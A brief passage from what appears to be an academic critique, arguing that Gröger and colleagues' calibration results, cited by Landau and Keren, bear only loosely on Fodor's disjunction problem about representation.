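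Landau and Keren also cite the calibration results of Gröger and colleagues as a practical case of Fodor's problem, but the two are only loosely related. Calibration corrects for chance similarity between two models, and the models still agreed about neighbours after this correction. Fodor's problem would remain even if every correlation were real, because a horse in bad light can reliably activate the dog pattern.
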